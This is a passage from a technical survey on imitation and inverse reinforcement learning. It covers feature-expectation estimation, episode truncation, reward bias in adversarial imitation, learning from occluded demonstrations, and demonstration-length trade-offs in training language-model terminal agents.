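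The constant feature with γ = 0.9 shows why this works. Its true total is 10, and ten-step recordings gave 6.51. If µ̂ is 6.51 everywhere, each residual is 1 + 0.9 × 6.51 − 6.51 = 0.349. The discounted visits add up to 10, so the correction is 3.49, and adding it to 6.51 gives exactly 10. With correct weights, the correction removes any error in µ̂. In practice the weights are estimates too, and the remaining bias depends on the product of their error and the error in µ̂. If both errors are 10%, the remaining bias is on the order of 1%.

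van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 300 repetitions for each sample size. For the value of a fixed policy, the standard deviation of the uncorrected estimate fell from 0.111 to 0.048 as the sample grew from 2,500 to 10,000 transitions, but its bias rose from 0.046 to 0.082. With the larger sample, an ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected estimate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. The correction reduced the bias to 0.014, and the corrected intervals contained the true value in 97% of the repetitions. With the smaller samples, coverage was 91% to 94%.

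Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of unequal length. One data set covers 731 illness episodes among employed men in the United States, 5,356 days in total. On each day the patient chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers estimate that ruling out doctor's visits during the first three days would lower the discounted number of visits by 0.225 per episode at γ = 0.9 (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251). In another data set, on 2,104 couples, they find no clear effect of removing sterilization as an option on the discounted number of births.

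To handle the unequal lengths, they sum the corrections over all transitions in all recordings and divide by the total number of transitions. This is the same pooling that fixed the example with states A and B. The standard error treats each recording as one observation and accounts for the variation in length, so the transitions from one long illness aren't treated as if they came from many independent patients.

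The method computes a standard error from the variation between many independent recordings, and a single run is only one recording. One could cut the run at each return to a chosen state, because the stretches between returns are independent of one another. But the theory also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability in every state, and the demonstrator in RiverSwim never swims backward.

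## Episodes that end early and steps that go unseen

RiverSwim has no end, so anyone who records it has to cut the recording off somewhere. Many other tasks do end, for instance when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. A recording that stops at that point is complete, because every later feature is 0, but one that stops because time ran out leaves later features out of the total. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, calls the first case termination and the second truncation. A time limit that is part of the task, like the final whistle in football, counts as termination. The state must then include the time remaining, or the Markov property no longer holds.

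Suppose a feature equals 1 while a robot is upright, the robot has a 5% chance of falling after each step, and γ is 0.9. The true feature expectation is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90. Recordings stop after ten steps, when 60% of the robots are still upright. The plain average of these recordings is 5.46, which is too low because it treats the upright robots as if they had fallen. Assuming that every run would have continued, even those that ended in a fall, gives x = 1 + 0.9x, so the estimate is 10, which is too high. The correct estimate adds a tail of γ¹⁰ × 6.90 = 2.40 to only the runs in which the robot was still upright when recording stopped. This raises the average by 1.44, to 6.90.

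A program can do this only if it receives the reason each run stopped. Before version 0.26, the library mainly signaled the end of an episode with a single "done" flag that covered both cases. Programs that relied on this flag treated runs stopped by a time limit as finished. Newer versions return a separate signal for each case.

### When looping pays more than finishing

Even with complete recordings and a correct µ̂, the end of an episode can distort the learned reward. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, it changes a policy's value by c times the expected discounted length of its episodes, so a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short ones.

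This matters for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method that tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and therefore all its feature expectations, without computing either. GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner's reward increases with D. Two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either one, the learner implicitly receives a reward of 0 after the episode ends.

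Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the problem with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A learner could instead go back from the middle to the start once before finishing. Let r₁ be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and r₂ the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The step back earns about 0, because the demonstrator never takes it. The two returns are

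direct: r₁ + γr₂,
with one loop: r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂.

The direct route is better only if r₁ < r₂(1 − γ²)/γ. At γ = 0.99, r₁ must be less than 0.0201 times r₂.

The discriminator's rewards are far from this ratio. Half of the demonstrator's steps go from the start to the middle, and so do half of the looping learner's, so D = 1/2 for that step. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3. Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms and give the resulting rewards as 0.3 and 0.477. Natural logarithms would give 0.693 and 1.099, but the comparison depends only on the ratio, which is 0.63 in either base. With the base-10 values, the direct route earns 0.77 and the route with one loop earns 1.06. Looping forever would earn 15.1 if the discriminator stayed the same. With a ratio of 0.63, the direct route earns the most only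 when γ is below 0.73.

Updating the discriminator as the learner improves doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly. Then D = 1/2 for both steps, their rewards are equal, and looping gives a higher return than copying the demonstrator whenever γ is above 0.618. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive the same threshold for demonstrations of any length, assuming an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the demonstrator's action and zero for any other. They call the effect survival bias.

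Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm avoids this problem because its weights can be negative. With one feature per state-action pair, the demonstrator's discounted total for the step from the start to the middle is 1, while a learner that loops forever has a total of about 50. The algorithm sets that step's weight to the difference, −49, and the next policy goes straight to the goal. This relies on the recordings being complete, because if they had been cut off, a total of 1 would not show that the demonstrator took the step only once.

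### When ending the episode pays more than continuing

The always-negative reward log D causes the opposite problem, which Jena and colleagues call termination bias. Suppose the demonstrator is a hopping robot that never falls, and the learner can either imitate it perfectly or fall over on the first step. Perfect imitation earns log(1/2) = −0.693 per step, or −69.3 in total at γ = 0.99. Falling ends the episode after a single penalty, which is only −4.6 even if the discriminator gives the fall a 1% chance of coming from the demonstrator. Imitation scores higher only when that chance is below about 10⁻³⁰.

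Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL, uses a third reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this reward is still biased negative early in training. An untrained learner behaves nothing like the demonstrator, so the discriminator identifies it easily and most of its rewards are negative. The learner can then learn to end episodes early before it learns to imitate anything.

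### Adding a state for after the end

To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the task ends and never leaves. An extra entry in the state vector is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator learns a reward r_a for this state as for any other, so finishing adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the return from the last step instead of 0. They found that training with this formula was much less stable than letting the learner collect the reward step by step.

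In the three-state example, the absorbing state brings the total discounted time to 100 for every policy, so adding a constant to all rewards no longer changes which policy is best. The demonstrator spends 98.01 of this time in the absorbing state, and a learner that loops once spends 96.06 there. The loop gains 0.29 in other rewards but loses 1.95 × r_a, where r_a is the reward in the absorbing state. Because the demonstrator and the learner both spend nearly all their time in that state, D is about 1/2 there and r_a is about 0.30. The loop therefore loses about 0.59, twice what it gains.

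Kostrikov and colleagues first tested how well a learner could perform from the bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no influence. A simulated hopping robot still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the demonstrator.

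They also used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations with a virtual reality headset. Given 600 of these, the always-positive reward without an absorbing state failed completely, while the version with the absorbing state learned quickly. (The full method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, also reuses old data so that it needs about a tenth as many steps in the environment. This is a separate improvement.)

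The program adds the absorbing state only if the last recorded state is terminal. If the data mark a run stopped by a time limit as terminal, a demonstrator that was still hopping appears to have entered the absorbing state. The discriminator then learns to associate that state with the demonstrator, so the fix would reward a learner for falling over, which leads to the same state.

### Tasks that can end in several ways

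A single absorbing state also makes all episodes look the same after they end. Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only opening the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors requires opening a red door before a blue one and ends when the blue one opens. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table gives the success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

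| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| With absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the always-positive reward, the agent almost never finished a task, and its episodes ran until the time limit. With a constant penalty, it solved Empty without any demonstrations, because only reaching the goal stopped the penalty. In GoToDoor, the same penalty sends the agent to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

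The absorbing state did worst on GoToDoor, with a success rate of 0.26. At γ = 0.99, a ten-step episode leaves 90% of the discounted time in the absorbing state. A learner that opens the wrong door after ten steps matches the demonstrator for all of that time, so the discriminator can detect the mistake only from the earlier steps. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state would make the difference visible for the rest of the run, provided that the program can access the type of ending. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which does not reuse old data, and found it slow to learn, so training difficulties may explain some of the shortfall. The evidence for the reward that can take either sign is also weaker than the table suggests, because its lead over the always-negative reward on RedBlueDoors is about five episodes out of 60.

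Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, obtained almost the reverse ranking on six simulated control tasks. With five demonstrations each, the returns as a fraction of the expert's were:

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.101 | 0.966 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 | 0.913 |
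| Always negative | 0.014 | 0.020 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.104 | 0.887 |
| Either sign | 0.014 | 0.324 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.105 | 0.912 |

The pattern in Wang's results follows from Kostrikov and colleagues' argument, although Wang concludes that the always-positive reward works surprisingly well and that this conflicts with their work. In the first four tasks, a fall ends the episode and a good policy keeps going, so survival bias helps. HalfCheetah and Reacher have episodes of fixed length, so neither bias can arise. On HalfCheetah, all eight reward functions Wang tried scored between 1.085 and 1.107.

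### Testing for the bias

Each bias helps on some tasks, so a single benchmark can't reveal it. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) therefore built a pair of tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep alternating in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm biased towards long episodes passes EarlyTerm+ and fails EarlyTerm−, and one biased towards short episodes does the opposite.

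Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. The result of a published comparison between GAIL and another method could therefore depend on which implementation the researchers used.

The current documentation for imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms, recommends avoiding the problem by evaluating only on episodes of fixed length. By default, the library raises an error if episodes vary in length when someone trains GAIL, AIRL or a method that learns from human preferences. Users can override this check, and it doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps.

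The documentation gives a second reason, which an absorbing state doesn't address. When designers choose how an episode ends, they reveal what they want. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it ends when the car reaches the top of the hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. An absorbing state lets all algorithms exploit this information equally, but a real task may not provide it. The documentation allows exceptions where the ending reveals little, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over.

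### A demonstrator who goes out of sight

Gymnasium's examples of truncation include a robot going out of bounds. When episodes end this way, some kinds of behaviour cut recordings short more often than others, so the missing steps differ systematically from the recorded ones. This systematic difference can also arise when an observer loses sight of the demonstrator in the middle of a recording.

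Suppose a guard spends half its time in the left hallway and half in the right. A camera sees it 90% of the time on the left but only 30% of the time on the right. The camera therefore records the guard on the left in 45% of all time steps, on the right in 15%, and not at all in 40%. Averaging over only the visible steps gives an estimate of 75% for the time spent in the left hallway. A longer recording gives the same 75% with a smaller standard error. If the camera had missed 40% of the steps in each hallway, the estimate would have been 50%, and the gaps would only have added noise.

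When the probability of seeing each step is known, dividing the observed counts by it removes the bias, so counts of 45 and 15 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 both become 50. But this doesn't work for places that the camera never sees. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi (2014) studied a robot that watches two others patrol the hallways of a building, sees only part of their route, and has to reach a goal without being detected. Bogert and Doshi match features over only the visible part, for both the patrollers and the model, so the gaps don't bias the comparison.

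The drawback is that a feature active only in hidden places contributes nothing to either side, so the data don't determine its weight. Bogert and Doshi say this leaves the problem under-constrained, and they had to use a search method that doesn't need gradients.

They report that their robot predicted the patrollers' positions significantly more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning and reached the goal undetected more often. In some cases it did as well as a robot that knew the patrollers' policies. But the two methods differed mainly in that theirs modelled how the patrollers make way for each other in a narrow corridor, so the result is weak evidence of how well matching on visible states handles occlusion.

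### Filling the gaps with expectation-maximization

Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, use the model to fill in what the observer missed. Let Y be the visible part of a recording and Z one possible way to complete it. Their estimate averages the feature totals over all completions, weighted by how probable each is under the current reward weights w. In discounted form, it is

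µ̂(w) = (1/m) Σ_Y Σ_Z P(Z | Y; w) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ),

where the inner sum runs over the completed recording. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Compute µ̂(w) with the current weights.
2. Treat this estimate as fixed, fit a maximum entropy model to it, and use the new weights in step 1.

A guard might disappear at one corner and reappear at another, with two possible routes between them. If the model gives the routes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate includes the features of both in proportion to their probabilities. The next fit may change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. This process can settle on a poor solution, so Bogert and colleagues restart it from several random weights and keep the result with the highest entropy.

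Part of an action can also be hidden. In one experiment, people sorted 24 balls, some soft. Cameras recorded their movements but not how hard they gripped. A gentle grip takes longer on average, so the duration of a movement gives some indication of the grip. From these recordings, a robot arm learned to sort the balls and to handle one kind gently.

As with bootstrapping in the gridworlds, the estimate now depends on the reward that the program is still fitting. If the program fills in steps wrongly in places that stay hidden, no data can correct the error.

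### Learning the patrol before time runs out

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to a robot that has to learn while it watches. In a simulated patrol with two guards, each able to see three cells ahead, they compared the original version, which processes all trajectories at once, with an incremental version that processes them one at a time, starting from the previous weights and updating the estimate as a running average. They averaged each result over 100 trials.

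Both versions learned the guards' behaviour about equally well in the end, but the incremental one was up to four times faster. With the original version, the robot reached the goal undetected in at most 40% of runs. With the incremental version, the robot succeeded in about 65% of runs when it could see the whole patrol. Much of this difference comes from timeouts. The original version timed out in more than half of the runs at low visibility and in 10% at full visibility. Both versions fill the gaps in the same way, so the experiment doesn't measure how much filling them helps. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) later reported a similar advantage with physical robots.

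Arora and colleagues also bound the error from hidden steps. Their program draws N random completions instead of summing over all of them, and the bound shrinks as N grows. But the completions come from the current model, so drawing more of them brings the estimate closer to what that model predicts, which can still differ from what the guards did.

(A footnote in the same paper says that many methods can usually drop repeated trajectories without affecting the learning. For a Monte Carlo average, this would be a mistake. If a guard takes one route on 80% of its rounds and another on 20%, removing repeats leaves one recording of each, and the estimate becomes 50%.)

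### What a missed observation reveals

Expectation-maximization doesn't automatically correct for visibility that depends on the state. In the two-hallway example, suppose that each time step is independent of the others and the program starts from the biased estimate of 75% on the left. It assigns 75% of the unseen steps to the left hallway. Adding these to the 45% of all steps that were seen on the left gives 45% + 0.75 × 40% = 75%, so the estimate doesn't change.

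The program also needs the camera's miss rates, which are 10% on the left and 70% on the right. Starting from the estimate of 75%, the probability that an unseen step was on the left is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.175) = 30%, and the new estimate is 45% + 0.3 × 40% = 57%. The next rounds give 51.4% and 50.2%, and the estimate converges to the correct 50%. In a real patrol, the sightings before and after a gap also help, because the guard can only have moved a limited distance in between.

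Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, assume a known probability P(ω | X) of each observation ω given the true trajectory X, and treat "nothing seen" as one more observation. With unlimited data, the true trajectory distribution satisfies the matching condition, because averaging P(X | ω) over the observations that occur gives back P(X). Replacing each observation with the single most likely trajectory lacks this property, so its error remains even with unlimited data.

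Their test involves a fugitive who carries a hidden tracking device and is trying to reach a safe house. A radio tower picks up its signals and estimates its position among 11 cells, less accurately at a distance. Behind a mountain range, the tower often misses the signal altogether. Bogert and colleagues compared four ways of using the data when the position estimates were fairly accurate:

- Replacing each observation with the most likely cell, and each missed signal with a particular cell, didn't improve with more trajectories. They included this as an unrealistic worst case.
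- Discarding missed signals stopped improving after very few trajectories.
- Filling the gaps by expectation-maximization, without using the reason for them, improved at first and then levelled off at a fairly high error.
- The new method kept improving and learned accurately.

With less accurate position estimates, the first three methods barely improved after the first few trajectories, and only the new method still learned accurately. A bias would produce this levelling off. The gap-filling method had two sources of bias, since it ignored that missed signals tend to come from behind the mountains and treated every received position as exact.

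The new method used the exact observation probabilities, which a real observer would have to estimate. It also guarantees only that the true distribution satisfies the matching condition, and other distributions may satisfy it too. In the extreme case where the observations are unrelated to the fugitive's position, P(X | ω) equals P(X) for any model, so every model satisfies the condition and the learner can learn nothing from the data.

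Real sensors also pick up things unrelated to the demonstrator. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, extend the gap-filling method to infer the source of each observation. They tested it on a 5×5 grid with 40 observations per time step, drawn equally from the demonstrator and from the other sources. Attributing every observation to the demonstrator caused no error without other sources, but the error rose rapidly as they added some. Given a partly reliable guess about each observation's source, the extended method did nearly as well with up to 13 other sources as a learner given the true trajectories.

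## Terminal agents trained on part of a long demonstration

Developers of language-model agents sometimes leave out the end of a demonstration on purpose, because training on long recordings is expensive. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) measured how much of each recording is worth keeping.

Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 59,400 recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, doing tasks in a computer terminal. At each step the agent reads the terminal's output and issues a command, for example to edit a file or run a test. The training is behavioural cloning, which raises the probability that the student gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) the teacher wrote. It doesn't involve computing feature expectations or matching feature totals.

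### Four cutoffs

Dang and colleagues trained four models on the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384 tokens of each recording, respectively. Each model then had eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard test for terminal agents.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
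| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Going from 12K to 16K took 15 more hours and added no successes overall. Eleven tasks improved, gaining 18 successes, but 13 got worse, losing 19. The 16K model repaired a failing Fortran build in seven of eight attempts, up from three. But it solved a web-scraping task only five times, while the 8K model always solved it. The 16K model often had a working script, then tried to fix a minor formatting problem and either got stuck in repeated corrections or broke the script.

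The 4K model tended to give up too early. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the missing late stages, in which the teacher recovers from errors. The cut may also distort what the student learns about when to stop. About two-thirds of the recordings are longer than 8K tokens, so an 8K cutoff removes their endings and leaves only endings from tasks the teacher finished quickly.

Each column describes one trained model. The reported variation of two or three successes either way comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so the drop from 29 tasks to 26 could be partly luck. The rise from 78 successes to 111 is too large to dismiss as luck, and two other benchmarks show the same rise and plateau.

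### A bound with two terms

Let T be the full number of decisions in a task and H the number the student trains on. The loss is low when the student gives the teacher's actions a high probability. Dang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's average loss over all T decisions exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

B(H) + √2 · Γ · M · √( (C(H) + ln(2/δ)) / N ).

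Many policies may fit the first H decisions equally well and then behave differently. The temporal supervision bias, B(H), is the difference between the worst such policy's loss over the whole task and the lowest possible loss. It is zero when H = T and is assumed never to rise as H grows.

The rest is the estimation term. N is the number of recordings, and M is the largest possible loss. C(H) is the logarithm of the number of policies that differ somewhere in the first H decisions, and it never decreases as H increases. Γ limits how much an error in the first H decisions can grow over the whole task.

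Cutting at H gives a better bound than full recordings when B(H) is smaller than the resulting drop in the estimation term. For a numerical example, take a task of 40 decisions, let √2 · Γ · M = 2, and let C(H) + ln(2/δ) = H. The bound for three amounts of data is then:

| H | B(H) | N = 250 | N = 1,000 | N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | **0.69** | 0.40 | 0.26 |
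| 30 | 0.04 | 0.73 | **0.39** | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.20** |

With 1,000 recordings, cutting at 30 adds 0.04 of bias and lowers the estimation term from 0.40 to 0.35. With 4,000, the same cut lowers that term by only 0.03, which is less than the added bias, so full recordings are better.

The bound explains the real plateau much less well. Γ equals 1 at full length by definition, because the two errors it compares are then the same. Using one larger Γ for every H therefore makes full recordings look worse than they are. If the 2 in the example came from Γ = 2, the full-length bound at N = 1,000 would be 0.20, and none of the cuts would have a lower bound unless Γ were also smaller for shorter recordings.

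A further difficulty is that C(H) has little room to grow. Two settings of a neural network's weights almost always give slightly different probabilities to the first command, so the first decision already separates nearly all of them. Dang and colleagues treat the bound only as a way to think about the trade-off. They also found that their models predict later tokens less well, even within the part of the demonstration used for training. This is consistent with a growing estimation problem, but the teacher's late actions may simply be less predictable.

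### The late steps were useful after all

A different training schedule removed the plateau. Dang and colleagues took the 8K model and continued training it on the longer recordings, now cut at 16K. This gave 123 successes, compared with 110 for training at 16K from the start. Keeping only the 75% of recordings whose continuations the 8K model found most probable gave 126, and a random 75% gave 122. Most of the gain at 16K therefore came from the schedule and not from the selection. The two-stage models also went through each long recording four times instead of twice, which may explain part of it. (The caption for these comparisons says that the one-stage, most-probable and least-probable results "are measured", which leaves the status of the others unclear.)

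Selection seems to matter more when the student keeps less data. At 12K, the most probable quarter gave 125 successes, a random quarter 116 and the least probable quarter 108. Keeping the most probable half at 16K also cut the total time for the two stages from 51 hours to 39 and still gave 122 successes.

Like the filtering of the taxi trips, this selection would bias a Monte Carlo estimate of feature expectations, here by dropping the teacher's unusual late behaviour. The results show some sign of this loss. At 16K, the model refined on the least probable 75% had fewer successes (114) than the one refined on the most probable 75%, but it solved more distinct tasks (30 compared with 26).

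### What carries over from feature matching

More recordings of the same length can't make up for the missing steps here either, because B(H) doesn't depend on the number of recordings. The same is true of the truncation error in Syed and Schapire's guarantee.

Training on next tokens doesn't give the student the wrong target that feature matching does. Suppose the teacher runs the tests once in its first 20 steps and twice later. A feature-matching learner that compares 20-step recordings with its own complete runs would learn to test once per task instead of three times, and it might drop the early test. A student trained on next tokens gets a correct example for each of the first 20 steps and none for the rest. It has to guess what to do later, but nothing in the data implies that the teacher tests only once.

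B(H) describes the worst policy that fits the beginning of the demonstration, not the average error of an estimator, so it is also not a bias in the statistical sense. Training may well find a better policy. For example, a model that learns to read error messages from the early steps of a task can use the same skill later. Abbeel and Ng's rule for the length of a recording doesn't apply either, because the training loss has no discount factor to make late steps negligible.

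### Learning which answers are correct

Next-token prediction can also fail when every demonstration is complete and correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem whose solution can be worded in millions of ways. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and then has to answer new questions, where any correct answer is acceptable. A whole answer counts as a single action.

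Next-token prediction is a form of maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable. Its guarantees usually assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a small known class. In the simplest case, a reward is a rule for which answers are correct. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

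One way to use maximum likelihood here is to give the learner one policy per rule, which picks uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them, a false rule accepts 10, and only one answer satisfies both. The demonstrator always gives that answer. The false rule's policy gives it a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's policy 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule however many demonstrations there are. The learner is then right 10% of the time, although copying the demonstrator would always be right.

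Allowing every distribution over the accepted answers fixes this example but not the underlying problem. If one candidate rule accepts every answer, no demonstration can contradict it, and maximum likelihood may then give any answer to a new question. These worst cases show that maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption, not that it usually does in trained language models.

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm starts every rule with a weight of 1 and goes through the demonstrations once:

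1. Answer the next question with whichever answer has the most total weight among the rules that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer and delete every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The rules behind the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those behind the demonstrator's. Step 3 therefore never adds more weight than step 2 removes, and the total weight never exceeds the number of rules. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so the learner makes at most log₂(number of rules) mistakes. With 1,000 rules, that is at most nine mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner when it is wrong. Without the doubling, some sets of 1,000 rules lead to at least 499 mistakes.

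Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the method is close to Syed and Schapire's game. Each rule becomes a feature that equals 1 when the rule accepts the answer. A policy's feature expectation for a rule is then its success rate under that rule, so a learner that does nearly as well as the demonstrator on every feature also does nearly as well under the true rule. The truncation error is zero because an answer is one action. When the demonstrator is always correct, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss within ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the adapted version of Syed and Schapire's method.

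This only works with complete demonstrations. The task usually isn't solved within the first 8K tokens of a long terminal session, so the true rule would reject them and step 2 would delete that rule. The algorithm is also impractical for now because it stores a weight for every rule. If the rules are neural networks, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Matching features of whole outputs

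Several groups tried matching features of language-model outputs in 2026. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) use the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model as features. For each piece of preceding text, they train the model to bring the average features of its continuations close to those of the reference text.

The data contain only one reference continuation per context, so each estimate is very noisy, but the noise doesn't change which feature expectations minimize the expected error. Suppose a feature equals 1 in half of the possible references and 0 in the other half, and the model produces it with probability q. The expected squared error against a single reference is ½(q − 1)² + ½q² = (q − ½)² + ¼. The noise adds ¼ whatever q is, so the best q is still ½.

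The model's and the reference's continuations are both eight tokens long, so there is no horizon mismatch. They start at many points in the recorded text, so the late parts still contribute, unlike in the truncated terminal recordings. The method did have one estimation bias, because it rescales the features using a matrix estimated from a few of the model's own continuations, which systematically shrinks the reference's features. More reference texts wouldn't reduce this shrinkage. Jelassi and colleagues correct for it by normalizing the length of the feature vectors.

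On coding questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 54.8% of the test problems after feature matching, 53.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests, and 48.3% after next-token training. On raw code without instructions, feature matching beat next-token training by 54.8% to 50.4%, but the two models' feature distances were almost the same (0.320 and 0.321), so a closer match can't fully explain the higher score. These are the best results for each method, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

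*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses only eight features of a whole response, including its length, its topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model. A classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses using these features. The model's reward is log D, as in some versions of GAIL, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration. The model receives this reward once per response, so it can't avoid a series of penalties by stopping early.

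The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, written for adults or for children. Next-token training on them produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, as judged by another language model. Adding the feature-based reward afterwards raised this win rate to 85.8%. Directly rewarding high helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered the win rate to 73.8%, so learning how these features look in the demonstrations worked better than maximizing the scores.

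A model can learn to match the style of demonstrations without becoming more accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs, using human fixes as demonstrations. When rewarded only for looking human, it learned to make small edits like the programmers' edits, but its fixes were correct no more often than before. Multiplying that reward by 1 for code that passed the tests and 0 for code that failed raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. The classifier for human-likeness received the complete program in both cases, so it had information about correctness, but it evidently learned to recognize human editing more easily than working code.

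## When exact matching copies chance

Jelassi and colleagues trained on many reference texts, so the noise in any single text averaged out. A learner with a small, fixed set of demonstrations fits its behaviour to a single noisy estimate µ̂. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the learned policy can then be systematically worse than the demonstrator, even though µ̂ is unbiased. In the paper's example, the demonstrator rarely flies through trees. If the recordings happen to contain more of these flights than usual, a learner that matches them exactly will fly through the trees too often.

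### Two states and a wrong action

Their proof uses a task with two states that lasts H steps, and the learner has N untruncated recordings. A run starts in state 2 with probability 1/√N and otherwise in state 1. The demonstrator's first action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, wherever the run started. State 2 also offers another action, which keeps the run in state 2. After the first step, the run stays in the same state until the end, and every step in state 1 earns a reward of 1.

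A tenth of all runs start in state 2. Suppose that N = 100, that exactly ten recordings start there, and that after the first step 45 are in state 1 and 55 in state 2. The standard error of this share is five percentage points, so the split is ordinary. The learner is given the dynamics. At each time step, it compares its frequency of each state-action pair with the recorded one, and it looks for the policy with the smallest total absolute difference.

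If the learner copies the demonstrator, it spends 50% of its runs in state 2 instead of 55%. Each of the two states is then off by 0.05, which adds 0.10 to the total difference at every later step, or 9.9 over all later steps when H = 100. If the learner takes the wrong action whenever it starts in state 2, it ends up there with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which matches the recordings exactly. The only difference is then 0.2 at the first step, with 0.1 from the action the demonstrator never took and 0.1 from the one it did take. The wrong action therefore gives a far better match, even though all ten recordings that start in state 2 show the right one.

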